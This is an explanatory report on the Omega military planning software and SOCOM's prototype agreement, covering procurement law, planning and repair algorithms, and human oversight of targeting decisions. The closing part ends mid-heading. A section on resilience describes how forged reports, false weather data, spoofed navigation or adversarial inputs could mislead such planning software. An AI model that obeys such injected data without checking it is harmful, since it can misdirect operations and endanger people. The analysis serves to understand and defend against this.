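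The U.S. Code does not define success, so the department decides when a company has completed a prototype. SOCOM could require experienced planners to grade Omega's plans blind, or it could require only a demonstration that pleased those who attended. Passing either test would make Smack eligible for production.

The law also does not tie the size of the production award to the size of the prototype. If the award exceeds $100 million, a senior official must justify it in writing and notify the defence committees in Congress. SOCOM could therefore spend 13 times the value of the prototype agreement on production before either requirement applied.

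Markoff expects Omega to go into production across several branches of the military "in the coming months", in Vincent's words. Other Pentagon software has taken years to move from prototype to production. The Pentagon began a system for federal background checks under a prototype OTA in 2018 and planned to deploy it fully in 2019, but did not sign the production OTA until 2021, according to GAO. The Space Force signed prototype OTAs for missile-warning command software in September 2023 and plans a production award in 2028.

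Smack's earlier prototypes for three services give it a head start on both, and any early production orders will probably come from them. Work on SOCOM's own prototype had barely begun when Markoff made his forecast.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has pushed officials towards OTAs. In March 2025 Defence Secretary Hegseth told the department to use them by default for programmes on its software acquisition pathway, a set of faster procedures for developing and updating software. In April President Trump issued an executive order directing the department to prefer them more generally. A further memo in November was intended to make military buying as flexible as possible, as GAO noted in 2026.

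GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) found no real increase in the use of OTAs and similar methods by that December, nine months after the instructions. The effect may have come later, since the department plans its budgets years ahead.

The law has hardly changed since 2024. PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, a September 2026 copy of section 4022, lists one amendment from 2025, which changed "Undersecretary" to "Under Secretary".

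Hegseth's January 2026 order on "any lawful use" wording could affect Smack more than any of this. If officials apply it to OTAs as well as contracts, Smack could not negotiate the right to refuse a lawful use of Omega. Markoff has said nothing publicly to suggest he would want that right.

### Faster deals, weaker checks

One argument for OTAs is that they are faster. Space Force officials told GAO that using one for the missile-warning software cut two to three months from a selection process they had expected to take five months. They let companies give oral presentations instead of following the more standardised procedure. Those extra months would be expensive for a start-up living on investors' money.

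OTAs are also supposed to bring in companies that would otherwise avoid the Pentagon. Many dislike having to set up a special accounting system or fear losing control of their inventions. A contracting official at the Space Development Agency, which buys military satellites, told GAO that OTAs had attracted firms that would not otherwise have worked with the agency.

The overall figures are less convincing because the Pentagon does not know how much OTA money nontraditional companies received. It committed $62.9 billion through OTAs from 2021 to 2024, and about 94 per cent of that went to agreements in which a nontraditional company took a significant part. But that share counts the full value of each agreement. If Lockheed Martin led a $200 million project and a small firm supplied one important sensor, the whole $200 million would count. The argument about access is fairly weak in Smack's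 case, because its founders set out to sell to the military. An OTA may still have saved them from hiring people to handle the paperwork.

Pentagon officials told GAO that standard contracts give them a better view of a company's costs than OTAs do and reduce the risk of overpaying. Of 18 weapon programmes that began with prototype OTAs, ten planned to switch to standard contracts for production, and only two planned to go straight to production without a new competition. The 18 programmes were mostly for missiles, guns and satellites, so they are an imperfect guide to software. The Space Force officials thought the direct route suited their programme because it was fairly small and mostly software, which is also true of Omega.

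SOCOM can lose at most $7.5 million during the prototype, but the risk of overpaying becomes more serious at the production stage. By then SOCOM's officers would have learned to use Omega, its data would be in Omega's formats, and no rival would be bidding. If Smack asked for $20 million a year, SOCOM would have little to compare the price with. SOCOM would also depend on one software company, which is what alarmed Emil Michael about Anthropic.

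Congress can't easily tell how often OTAs produce anything that troops use. The Pentagon counts its production OTAs, which were worth about $2 billion in 2024, but has no reliable count of prototypes that led to standard production contracts. It reported 48 such contracts to Congress for 2023, but GAO found that only seven were standard production contracts and most of the rest were OTAs. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of the form. GAO recommended a proper tracking system, and the Pentagon agreed.

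AI purchases have a similar problem. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 of them at four agencies, including the Pentagon, and found that none of the agencies systematically collected lessons from them. Officials therefore miss chances to learn from one another which testing requirements or data-rights terms worked. For example, the Marine Corps may never hear about a good test that SOCOM writes for Omega.

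The public will learn less than Congress. Section 4021 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code protects a company's proposal, along with business plans and technical information it submits in confidence, from freedom-of-information requests for five years after the Pentagon receives them. Smack's proposal could therefore stay closed until 2031. The protection does not cover the agreement itself or SOCOM's own test results, but officials could withhold those as classified or commercially sensitive.

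None of this means that an OTA makes a project more likely to fail. The Army began developing a longer-range howitzer under an OTA in 2019 and cancelled it in 2023 after finding that the gun could not withstand repeated firing. GAO attributes the failure to immature technology, not to the type of agreement. Pentagon officials told GAO that a well-written OTA can't make up for a badly planned purchase.

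### A larger prototype agreement

DEFCON AI, which makes simulation and planning software for military logistics, has a much larger prototype agreement with the Marine Corps under the same section of the law. In its announcement, the company is also describing its own success, but the announcement includes several facts that are missing for Omega.

| | Omega | DEFCON AI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
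| Buyer | SOCOM | Marine Corps headquarters, for logistics |
| Maximum value | $7.5 million | $115 million |
| Length | Not disclosed | Five years, in a base year and four further phases |
| First-year value | Not disclosed | $20 million |
| First-year work | Not disclosed | Build and run the system through which the Marine Corps approves and installs logistics software |
| Testing | Not disclosed | Exercises meant to reflect the confusion of real operations |
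| Official quoted | None | Colonel Jose Gonzalez |

The first year of DEFCON AI's agreement is worth more than two and a half times the entire Omega agreement. The DEFCON AI agreement's total value also exceeds $100 million, the threshold at which the head of the contracting office must certify in writing that an OTA is essential to the prototype's success. Omega is far below that threshold, so SOCOM did not need the certification.

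Even the fuller announcement does not include criteria for success. Gonzalez spoke of the Marine Corps' need for advanced logistics tools but did not describe any test of DEFCON AI's product. A five-year agreement to run software for a whole service also looks more like an ordinary service contract than a prototype. The law's broad definition of a prototype allows it, which is one reason critics worry about how much spending OTAs now cover. Smack's smaller agreement is closer to what most people would call a trial.

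### SOCOM's other purchases of AI

SOCOM has used OTAs for years. By Innes's count, it signed three in the 2018 fiscal year, seven in 2019, 40 in 2020, and nine in 2021 by the time of his presentation. The software firm Knowmadics has also announced one with the command. The agreement with Smack was therefore routine and does not by itself show unusual enthusiasm for Omega.

In April 2026 SOCOM gave Beacon AI a four-year, $50 million contract for pilot software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Contract Will Give Military Pilots Access to More AI* (2026). The software uses the weather, the route and the pilot's actions to help the pilot make quicker decisions in flight. The contract averages $12.5 million a year, well above the most that SOCOM would pay for the whole Omega prototype.

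SOCOM can use a standard contract when a product is finished. In June, Sea Machines (2026) announced a five-year contract that lets special operations forces order as many kits as they need to make boats steer themselves. Omega could get a similar contract if the prototype succeeds.

Special operations forces also build some tools themselves. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads SOCOM's Air Force component, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 about one that his staff built on the first day of the war with Iran. Top Secret intelligence about threats to aircraft used to take 20 to 30 minutes to reach a crew, because people had to convert it to the lower Secret level first. The new tool did this in two or three seconds, with people supervising the process instead of handling each item, according to *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026).

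A drone flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers 100 to 150 kilometres in 20 to 30 minutes, far enough to enter the range of a missile battery that analysts already knew about. Conley said the command had data showing the tool had saved many aircraft in 60 days, but he did not give a number. Seck's report contains no error rate either, and an error could leave out a threat or reveal a secret source. The tool passes on information and does not write plans, so it is weak evidence for Omega. It does show that a small team with urgent work and users close by can put AI into service without waiting for a procurement.

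Vincent writes that SOCOM is "fast-tracking" frontier AI, but she does not attribute the phrase to an official. The nearest official statements are about buying quickly in general. Innes told companies in slides that "we need to move even faster" and asked whether they could keep up. On the day of Smack's announcement, Evangelista, Teeter and Panter (2026) discussed in *Lessons for Pentagon Procurement from the Special Operations Enterprise* what the rest of the Pentagon could learn from special operations about buying commercial technology, chiefly drones. The lessons came from competitions and marketplaces that Cara Teeter, the chief technology officer for special operations forces, and Bonnie Evangelista, another Pentagon official, had set up.

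SOCOM is also building up its own buying organisation. Military Embedded Systems' *USSOCOM increasingly transforming into its own service, SOF Week reveals* describes a command that increasingly resembles a full military department, with its own acquisition system and suppliers.

That effort includes a shared place to test software. Harper (2026) reports in *SOCOM seeks common PaaS environment to support testing and fielding* that SOCOM published a draft plan for a common software platform near its Tampa headquarters on 21 October 2026, five days before Smack's announcement. PaaS stands for "platform as a service", a ready-made computing environment in which several companies can run their programs without each building its own. SOCOM wants to use it to check whether products exchange data properly, whether they keep working when something breaks, and whether they behave unexpectedly when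 connected to one another.

The contractor would also help products get the security approval they need to run on military networks. That process can be slow and expensive for a small company. Vincent does not say in the article whether Omega has been through it.

Nobody has publicly linked the platform to Omega, but the platform would suit a planning tool that depends on other companies' data. For example, a tester could cut the feed of tanker positions and see whether Omega warned the staff or kept scheduling tankers from old data. SOCOM was still doing market research, with companies' replies due on 5 November, so the Omega prototype may be well under way before the platform exists.

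## How the Omega prototype makes and repairs a plan

The fullest public account of Omega at work comes from a 14-minute video that Smack made and usually shows only to generals. The company shared it with Military Times, which described it in September 2026. The video follows a plan for joint fires through all three decision horizons, from the coming months to the present. The article does not indicate that the reporter used the software or saw it work on a problem that Smack had not chosen.

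### One planning cycle

A commander first uploads intelligence reports and planning documents, which give Omega the background a staff would otherwise read during mission analysis. The commander then narrows the problem by selecting factors such as units and boundaries. A boundary is a line on the map between neighbouring units' areas, and units normally have to coordinate before firing across it.

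Omega then generates high-level plans and detailed workflows, and gives the commander options with the pros and cons of each. Markoff told Military Times that the output looks like what a human would create and that users can adjust it. Officers can therefore check it as they would a colleague's work, though it may contain different kinds of mistakes.

During the operation, the commander monitors progress and changes the plan as new intelligence reports, inventory lists or weather forecasts arrive. Markoff told Vincent that Omega repairs a plan in seconds and shows commanders where they "actually stand against their objectives". Software can count finished tasks by itself, but somebody still has to judge whether those tasks had the intended effect.

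In March 2026, Smack Technologies promised planning "in seconds" at all three horizons, but in August it promised campaign planning "in minutes" and updates "in seconds". The August claim is more plausible because making a new plan for several months involves far more choices than repairing one. Smack didn't state in either announcement how large the plan was or whether the time includes loading the documents and checking the result.

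### Two aircraft and two camps

The video compares Omega's job to Amazon's "last-mile delivery problem", finding the most efficient way to get a package to its destination. Markoff said that users also want the software to coordinate humanitarian work, which Smack's contracts have not focused on so far. Relief flights are a convenient example because they involve the same arithmetic as weapons and targets.

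Suppose aircraft A and B each carry one load of food. Camp 1 is worth 10 and camp 2 is worth 8, perhaps because of the number of hungry people in each. One load is enough for either camp. A has a 0.9 chance of reaching camp 1 and a 0.8 chance of reaching camp 2. B has a 0.8 chance of reaching camp 1 but only a 0.3 chance of reaching camp 2, because it struggles on camp 2's short runway.

Sending B to the more valuable camp and A to the other works better than the obvious plan, which sends the best aircraft, A, to the more valuable camp. On average, B then delivers 0.8 × 10 = 8.0 and A delivers 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, a total of 14.4. Under the obvious plan, A delivers 0.9 × 10 = 9.0 and B delivers 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, a total of 11.4. The other two possible plans send both aircraft to the same camp.

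| Plan | Average value delivered | Chance that camp 1 gets food | Chance that camp 2 gets food |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to camp 1, B to camp 2 | 11.4 | 90% | 30% |
| B to camp 1, A to camp 2 | 14.4 | 80% | 80% |
| Both to camp 1 | 9.8 | 98% | 0% |
| Both to camp 2 | 6.9 | 0% | 86% |

Aircraft A is better at both camps, but only slightly at camp 1 and by much more at camp 2. Sending it to camp 1 gains 1.0 there and loses 4.0 at camp 2. An officer who ranks the aircraft and the camps separately, then pairs them in rank order, will miss this difference.

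The table also shows what useful pros and cons might be. Sending both aircraft to camp 1 would raise its chance of supply from 80 to 98 per cent but leave camp 2 with nothing. A commander might choose that plan if camp 1 had only a day's food left. The plan with the highest average is best only if the values of 10 and 8 include everything the commander cares about.

The general formula for the average value delivered is:

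V = Σᵢ vᵢ [ 1 − Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ ]

Here vᵢ is the value of destination i, pᵢⱼ is the chance that an aircraft of type j gets through to it, and xᵢⱼ is the number of aircraft of type j that the planner sends there. Π multiplies the terms together to give the chance that every aircraft sent to a destination fails. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds, and Σ adds up the results for all the destinations. The planner looks for the whole numbers xᵢⱼ that make V as large as possible without using more aircraft of any type than are available. If both aircraft go to camp 1, V is 10 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.2) = 9.8.

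*Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) describes the military version, in which weapons replace aircraft and targets replace camps. It adds a second aim, keeping down the cost of the weapons fired. With two aims there is usually no single best plan, so the planner looks for every plan that can't be improved on one aim without doing worse on the other. This would be a natural way to produce options for a commander, such as a plan that delivers 9.0 with one aircraft and another that delivers 14.4 with two. Smack has not said whether Omega works this way.

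The formula assumes that failures are independent. If only a storm could stop A on the way to camp 1, and the same storm would also stop B, sending B as well would leave the chance of supplying the camp at 90 per cent instead of raising it to 98. Enemy action can have the same effect in a military plan, since a radar that detects one aircraft on a route may well detect the next.

### Why the number of plans grows so fast

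There are only four ways to assign two aircraft to two camps. With 20 aircraft and 10 destinations, there are 10²⁰ ways, because each aircraft can go to any of the 10. A computer that checked a billion assignments every second would need about 3,200 years to check them all.

If each aircraft could also leave at any of 24 hours, there would be about 4 × 10⁴⁷ plans. Timing can improve the result. Suppose B flies to camp 1 first and A waits for news. A then goes to camp 2 if B gets through, or to camp 1 if B fails. The average rises from 14.4 to 14.9, but camp 2 waits longer for its food.

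The simplest shortcut is to choose the most valuable flight first and then the next most valuable. In the example, this sends A to camp 1, because 9.0 is the largest value available, and B then adds 2.4. The total is 11.4, about a fifth below the best. A program can improve on this by trying swaps. Swapping A and B raises the total to 14.4, but in a large plan the program may reach a point where no single swap helps even though a much better plan exists.

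Exact methods guarantee the best answer by ruling out whole groups of plans at once. Once a program has found a plan worth 14.4, it can calculate that no plan with A at camp 1 delivers more than 11.4 and ignore them all. Good solvers can often handle 20 aircraft and 10 destinations this way, despite the 10²⁰ possible plans. But *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer quickly as the problem grows. The paper describes exact methods as impractical for large cases with several aims. A planner for a whole campaign will therefore usually have to accept a good plan without proof that it is the best.

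### What each part of Omega could do

Markoff told Vincent that Omega consists of small, specialised models that use methods "ranging from classical planning algorithms to deep reinforcement learning". In a few places it also uses another company's large language model, whose answers it ties to what Smack calls a context graph. Smack has not published a diagram of how these parts fit together, so the account below is mostly inferred from what each method does well.

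Some of the small models probably assess the current situation. Markoff told Cerebral Valley that Smack's models first combine sensor data and align it in space and time, then decide how to respond. The Next Web reported that Omega also uses computer vision. In the relief example, one model might detect floodwater on camp 2's runway in a satellite image, and another might estimate that the flood cuts A's chance of landing from 0.8 to 0.2. The planning software needs such numbers before it can begin, and any error in them will carry through every later step.

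Classical planning algorithms work from explicit rules about what must be true before each action and what will be true after it. Unloading at camp 2, for example, requires an aircraft on the ground there, and afterwards the camp has food. The program searches for a chain of actions from the present situation to the goal. It can also handle the kind of timing that Markoff described to Defense One, in which one task has to happen a set number of seconds before another. If the lorries have to reach the runway no more than 30 minutes before the aircraft lands, the program treats this as a limit on the difference between the two times. When limits conflict, it can identify which ones can't all be met.

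*The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014) traces the method, known as replanning, back to STRIPS, a 1972 robot system that detected when its plan had failed and made a new one. In *Applying an AI Planner to Military Operations Planning*, Wilkins and Desimone (1993) described SOCAP, a prototype with much the same purpose as Omega. It combined a classical planner with a colour map to develop joint courses of action quickly. Markoff's colleagues in Mosul were still planning in PowerPoint 23 years later, so building a prototype does not guarantee that staffs will use it.

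Deep reinforcement learning, which Smack carries out in its simulator, could help where the effects of a choice take weeks to appear. A trained network might rate holding A in reserve above using it today, because in many simulated campaigns a reserve aircraft proved useful later. The network could also quickly suggest a few promising pairings out of the 10²⁰, and a classical program could then check the fuel and times and reject any pairing that breaks a rule.

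The language model is the component most likely to read the documents that a commander uploads and to write the pros and cons in plain English, though Markoff says only that its role is "narrowly scoped". Its errors could still matter a great deal. If the model reads "no landings after 18:00" as "no landings before 18:00", the rest of the software will produce a consistent plan for the wrong hours. If it leaves the rule out, nobody may notice until an aircraft arrives in the dark. Omissions were the more common kind of failure in Scale AI's test of mission analysis.

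In computing, a graph is a set of items with links between them. A context graph for the relief operation might link aircraft B to "needs a long runway" and camp 2 to "has a short runway". Tying the language model's answers to the graph probably means giving the model the relevant entries and requiring it to rely on them. The model should then make up less, but it would still repeat any outdated entries. The same graph might also hold the links between objectives, tactics and tasks, which would make repairs much easier, though Markoff has not said that it does.

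### Repairing a plan

Suppose B breaks down before take-off. Under the best plan, A was going to camp 2, where it would deliver 6.4 on average. Sending it to camp 1 instead raises the average to 9.0. A busy staff could easily miss this because A can still do its original task.

If A is already in the air, turning round might cut its chance of reaching camp 1 to 0.6. The move would then deliver only 6.0, so A should carry on to camp 2. A program that repairs plans therefore needs each aircraft's current position and remaining fuel.

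The move also affects other people. Lorries and doctors may be waiting at camp 2, and another relief agency may have sent its own supplies elsewhere because it expected A to arrive. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) assigns a penalty to such disruption. In the example, moving A gains 2.6, so A should keep to the old plan if the penalty is larger than that. Tewari works at the investment firm Omega Venture Partners, which is not among Smack's named investors.

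Tewari's mathematical model implies that a planner should repair a plan when the damage is small, make a new one when the damage is large, and give up the goal when even the best new plan isn't worth carrying out. Damage means the broken task plus everything that depends on it. If each task in a 12-task plan depends on the one before, breaking one at random affects 6.5 tasks on average. Splitting the 12 into three separate chains of four lowers the average to 2.5. The pulses that Markoff expects in a war with China would have long chains of dependent tasks, so a single breakdown could do enough damage to make a new plan the better choice.

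*Finding what to change*

Planning programs can limit the damage by storing the plan as a tree, with broad tasks at the top and the specific actions that carry them out at the bottom. This resembles the structure of objectives, tactics and tasks that Markoff describes. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) tests three programs that repair such trees. Two of them look for another way to do the task just above the failure, and move further up the tree only if that doesn't work. If camp 2's runway floods, for example, such a program would look for another way to deliver the food, such as a parachute drop, before it reconsidered whether to supply the camp at all.

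The third program builds a new plan whose opening must match everything that has already happened. It was often the slowest of the three, and it can't solve some problems that the others can. Suppose a lorry has taken food to a river, but the bridge is down. The planner's rules contain one complete method for delivery by lorry and another for delivery by boat. The first two programs can abandon the lorry method halfway and start the boat method from the beginning. The third rejects that plan because none of its methods begins with a lorry and ends with a boat.

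Smack says Omega can repair plans but has not said which approach it uses, so it is unclear which failures it can repair. The three programs also differed in speed depending on the size of the problem. One simulates the rest of the plan to find later failures, which worked well for small problems. Another records how actions depend on each other, which takes more work at first but helped with larger problems. A joint campaign would be much larger than the standard test problems Zaidins and colleagues used, such as scheduling satellites.

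*Keeping the old plan or starting again*

Repairing a plan usually leaves more of it in place than planning from scratch. Tewari cites a 2006 experiment by Fox and colleagues in which repair changed 8.9 per cent of the actions in the plan's first step, while replanning changed 66 per cent. With repair, a staff that had already sent out orders would have to correct them for a few units rather than for most.

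Nebel and Koehler proved in the 1990s that, in the worst case, adapting an old plan is no easier than making a new one. Smack's figure of "seconds" may be typical of the repairs it has tried, but Smack can't guarantee it for every plan.

Repeated repairs also create a problem that Tewari calls patch debt. Each repair works around the last, and after ten of them the tankers may be flying strange routes for reasons that no longer apply. At some point it is better to make a new plan. Omega would need some way to recognise that point, such as regularly making a new plan in the background and comparing it with the repaired one.

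If Omega can write a whole new plan in minutes, saving computing time is only a minor reason to repair the old one. The main reason is that people are already acting on it. Tewari proves a version of this for a simplified model with one planner and no enemy. A commander using Omega would want to see how many units each repair affects, as well as how much it improves the plan's score.

### Working without a link to headquarters

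Markoff told Vincent that Smack designed Omega to withstand attacks on AI, false sensor readings and poisoned data in three main ways. First, it doesn't need a constant connection to the cloud. Its models are small enough to run on computers at separate sites, which Markoff calls nodes. Each node works within a "harness" set by a higher headquarters, solves problems locally when communications fail, and sends its data once communications are restored. The harness is presumably a set of goals and limits, much like the one Markoff described to Terrill for Alpha.

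Running Omega locally protects it against a jammed satellite link or the loss of a distant data centre, both of which are likely in a major war. Other companies offer similar protection. Rune Technologies, which Salesforce agreed to buy in October 2026, makes logistics software for units whose communications are failing, according to IBTimes UK's *Salesforce Buys Startup Building Military Software for War Zones Without Internet* (2026). Omega's use of an outside language model could be a weak point, because any function that depends on that model will stop when the link fails unless the model also runs locally.

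A node that keeps working still doesn't know what it has missed. Suppose A and B fly from different bases, each with its own node, and A's node loses contact. B may have broken down, or only the radio may have failed. A's choice has four possible results:

| | B is still flying to camp 1 | B has broken down |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to camp 2 | 14.4 | 6.4 |
| A diverts to camp 1 | 9.8 | 9.0 |

If A diverts and B is still flying, both aircraft go to the same camp and the other camp gets nothing. A should therefore keep to the plan unless the chance that B has broken down is more than about 64 per cent. Headquarters could work this out in advance and add a rule to the harness that A carries on to camp 2 after losing contact. But it can't do the same for every combination of failures in a campaign with thousands of tasks.

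The problem gets harder when several nodes change their plans at once. *The Metrics Matter!* discusses research on conflicts between agents that replan separately in a shared, changing environment. For example, two nodes might each assign the same tanker and discover the mistake only when two aircraft arrive to refuel. *Distributed Marginal Return* proposes a way for separate agents to divide targets with little communication, which would help when the link is poor but not when it is down. Once contact returns, someone also has to decide which node's changes to keep.

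### Algorithms that people can check

As a second protection, Omega pairs classical planning algorithms with generative ones. Markoff describes the classical algorithms as "deterministic and explainable". An investigator can therefore rerun the calculation, get the same plan, and see why the program chose one action over another.

This should catch many of the errors that generative models make. If a language model proposes sending A to both camps at 09:00, a classical program will reject the plan because one aircraft can't be in two places at once. An enemy might also find an odd pattern of input that makes a neural network fail, as researchers did with the Go program KataGo. Any plan the network then proposed would still have to satisfy the rules on fuel, range and time.

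But a checker can enforce only the rules that someone has written, and it relies on numbers from elsewhere. Suppose a false weather report lowers A's chance of reaching camp 2 from 0.8 to 0.2. The reverse pairing then seems to be worth only 9.6, so the program chooses the obvious plan, worth 11.4. The calculation is correct and the choice is easy to explain, since bad weather at camp 2 would make A more useful at camp 1. But the weather is fine, so the operation delivers 3.0 less than it could have.

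The values can also be wrong, and the error may stay hidden until something else changes. While both aircraft are flying, sending B to camp 1 and A to camp 2 is the best plan whether camp 1 is worth 1 or 35, so using a value of 10 when the true value is 7 does no harm. Once B breaks down, the error affects where A should go. At the true value of 7, A would deliver 6.3 at camp 1 and 6.4 at camp 2, so it should have stayed on course to camp 2. Staff who had used the wrong value for weeks without trouble would have little reason to question it during a repair that takes seconds.

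A program could warn people about this by showing how much a value would have to change before another plan became better. After the breakdown, it would show that A should divert only if camp 1 is worth more than about 7.1. A commander can probably say whether camp 1 matters more than camp 2, even if they can't say whether it is worth exactly 10. Markoff has not said whether Omega gives such warnings.

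Deterministic software also has a disadvantage in war, because an enemy who obtained a copy could try to predict its plans. The enemy would also need to guess the input data, but could improve the odds by using decoys to supply some of it.

### Vetted data for training, live data for plans

The third protection is offline learning. Smack vets data before training on it, so false reports should not gradually make a model worse. Markoff added that because Omega consists of many small models, the company can retrain only the one that needs it and quickly send out a checked update. If runway conditions change, for example, Smack could update only the model that estimates landings.

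This does not stop false data from misleading a plan today. A model trained on clean data can still receive a forged message that B has broken down. It then sends A to camp 1, which would be correct if the message were true. But B is still flying, so both aircraft arrive there, and the average value delivered falls from 14.4 to 9.8. Retraining the model would not help, because its response was sensible given the information it had.

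An enemy could exploit the same features that make Omega useful in Smack's video. The commander updates the plan with intelligence reports, inventory lists and weather forecasts, and a false entry in any of them can change the plan. Faster repair makes the problem worse if people approve changes before anyone has checked the report. An enemy who could make Omega move tankers every hour might cause a lot of disruption without destroying anything.

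Smack's ability to combine many kinds of sensor data may help here. If a message reports that B is on the ground while radar shows it in the air, the software could flag the conflict and wait. This works only if the sources are independent. Three reports of an aircraft's position are no better than one if all three rely on the same satellite navigation signal and the enemy is faking it.

The harm caused by waiting also varies. An hour spent confirming B's breakdown might not matter to a camp with a week's food, but a staff with an aircraft already in flight may have only seconds. A sensible system would require more evidence for a change that affects many units or that nobody can reverse. Markoff has described how Smack checks data before training, but he has not publicly explained how Omega checks the live reports it uses for planning.

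Units that have lost contact also can't receive a corrected model until a link returns, so two headquarters may run different versions for days. Given the same report about a flooded runway, one version might send A to camp 2 and the other might divert it. Staffs comparing the two plans would first have to work out whether they disagreed about the facts or were only using different software.

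## Who decides when software drafts the plan

Smack says that officers decide. Omega offers a commander several options, and the commander picks one or changes it. Markoff says people in uniform are responsible for whether the military uses the software lawfully. But when Smack announced its August 2026 funding, he also said that the whole decision-making process had to become more autonomous, and that the military should keep people only where they are "ethically and strategically valuable".

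He did not list the steps in either group.

### Steps that people could skip

Calculation is easy to justify handing to software, because working out 200 flight times by hand doesn't improve anyone's judgement. Markoff told Military Times that Omega does calculations too complicated for anyone to want to do on a whiteboard. Copying data between programs is another good candidate for automation. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says staff used to need eight or nine systems to process a target, with people "literally moving detections left and right", according to KTVZ.

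Checks that seldom find anything are harder to judge. Suppose an officer looks at a recent photograph of every target and finds a mistake once in a thousand. The check almost never changes anything, so it looks like waste. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 13,000 targets were struck in the first month of the 2026 war with Iran. Over that many targets, the check would catch 13 mistakes, and any of those 13 targets could be a clinic or a school.

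Choosing among options also gives a commander less control than it seems to, because the software has already left some out. In the invented strait, a staff might offer bombing, night convoys or a landing. A program that scores plans by launchers destroyed would rank the convoys last and might never show them. The commander would then choose between two ways of attacking the coast without knowing that night convoys were an alternative to attacking it.

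### Approving a repair

Suppose a plan has 3,000 linked tasks, and the software changes 200 of them in ten seconds after a tanker breaks down. An officer who spent one minute checking each change would need three hours and 20 minutes, by which time the revised plan would be useless. If the officer instead approved the changes after ten seconds, almost all of them would go unread.

A commander could instead approve limits in advance. A change that only moves a tanker could go through automatically, while any change to a strike's target, weapon or time would go to a named officer. If 12 of the 200 changes needed an officer's review, four officers spending two minutes on each would finish in six minutes, which is much slower than ten seconds but quick enough for many repairs.

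A person needs to consider the time of a strike because it can change who is nearby. Suppose the commander approved a 02:15 strike on a launcher next to a fish market, and the repair moves the strike to 07:45. The launcher and the missile are the same, but the market is now open. The software can flag this only if somebody recorded that the approval depended on the market being empty.

A bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would require extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). That would help with a plan the software rates as uncertain, but not with the fish market, where the software reports no uncertainty. The same article finds nothing in the bills before Congress that settles how much time, information and independence people need for their approval to protect anyone. An article in The Cove,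 an Australian Army professional journal, drafts procedures that units could use until formal doctrine arrives.

### What the law requires

The law of armed conflict applies to an attack whether a person or a program planned it. Three of its duties matter most here.

*Distinction* means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian buildings. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precaution* means doing what is feasible to confirm what a target is and to reduce harm, for example by choosing a smaller weapon or a different hour. It also means calling off an attack if new facts show that it would be unlawful. The United States has not ratified the 1977 treaty that sets out these duties most fully, but it accepts the basic duties as binding.

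Software could make precaution easier by quickly comparing 24 possible strike times and identifying the one that endangers the fewest people. Proportionality is harder to automate, because a program that searches for the best plan needs numbers that the law does not provide. If a developer values a launcher at 10 and sets a penalty of 6 for each expected civilian death, the program will recommend a strike expected to kill one civilian but not two. If the penalty is 4, it will also recommend a strike expected to kill two. Unless the judgement is kept out of the program altogether, whoever sets the penalty makes part of the legal decision.

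Responsibility stays with people and states whatever tools they use, as Just Security explains, but investigators may find it much harder to trace. A bad result could come from old data, a faulty recommendation, a careless operator or all three. An honest and reasonable mistake is not normally a war crime, and if an analyst trusted the database, the planner trusted the analyst and the commander trusted the plan, each may have acted reasonably. Investigators can use Markoff's principle to decide where to look, but they may find no one there at fault.

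### What Pentagon policy covers

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It requires designers to build these weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. That phrase doesn't require a person to approve every strike. The Pentagon's official summary adds that the weapons must perform well under realistic conditions, and that their users must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

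The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so on a plain reading it doesn't cover planning software. Omega gives commanders ranked courses of action, and *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, lists software that does this among the tools the directive misses.

The boundary between planning software and weapons could still move. Smack said in August that Alpha would carry Omega's reasoning to troops and to "autonomous systems". A soldier who receives a target from the software can refuse it, but if the target goes to an armed drone, the last person involved may be the officer who set the drone's limits hours earlier. The drone would then fall under the directive, and the Pentagon might have to test the planning software as part of the weapon.

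Most of the Pentagon's 2026 policy is about adopting AI faster. In a January memo, Defence Secretary Hegseth set up seven projects, including one to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support. In March, his deputy Steve Feinberg ordered stable, long-term funding for the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and command software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In June, President Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*.

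Trump also ordered an update to Directive 3000.09. Tech Jack Solutions' *Trump Signs NSPM-11* (2026) puts the deadline at about 3 September, though it is a weak source for the date. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. An update could bring planning software under the directive or loosen the rules on weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that he feared the department would move too fast to think through the consequences.

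Congress may settle the matter first. The House version of the annual defence bill would make the Pentagon extend the directive to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". The Senate version covers autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. Commanders would have to be able to supervise and stop the use of force, and staff would train to question the software's output. Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

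| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Does it cover Omega? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | In force | Yes, through the people who plan and carry out attacks |
| Directive 3000.09 | In force, with an update ordered | Probably not, unless Omega directs a weapon |
| Senate defence bill | Draft | Probably, when Omega helps choose targets |
| House defence bill | Draft | Almost certainly, once the Pentagon revises the directive |

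### Whether people question the advice

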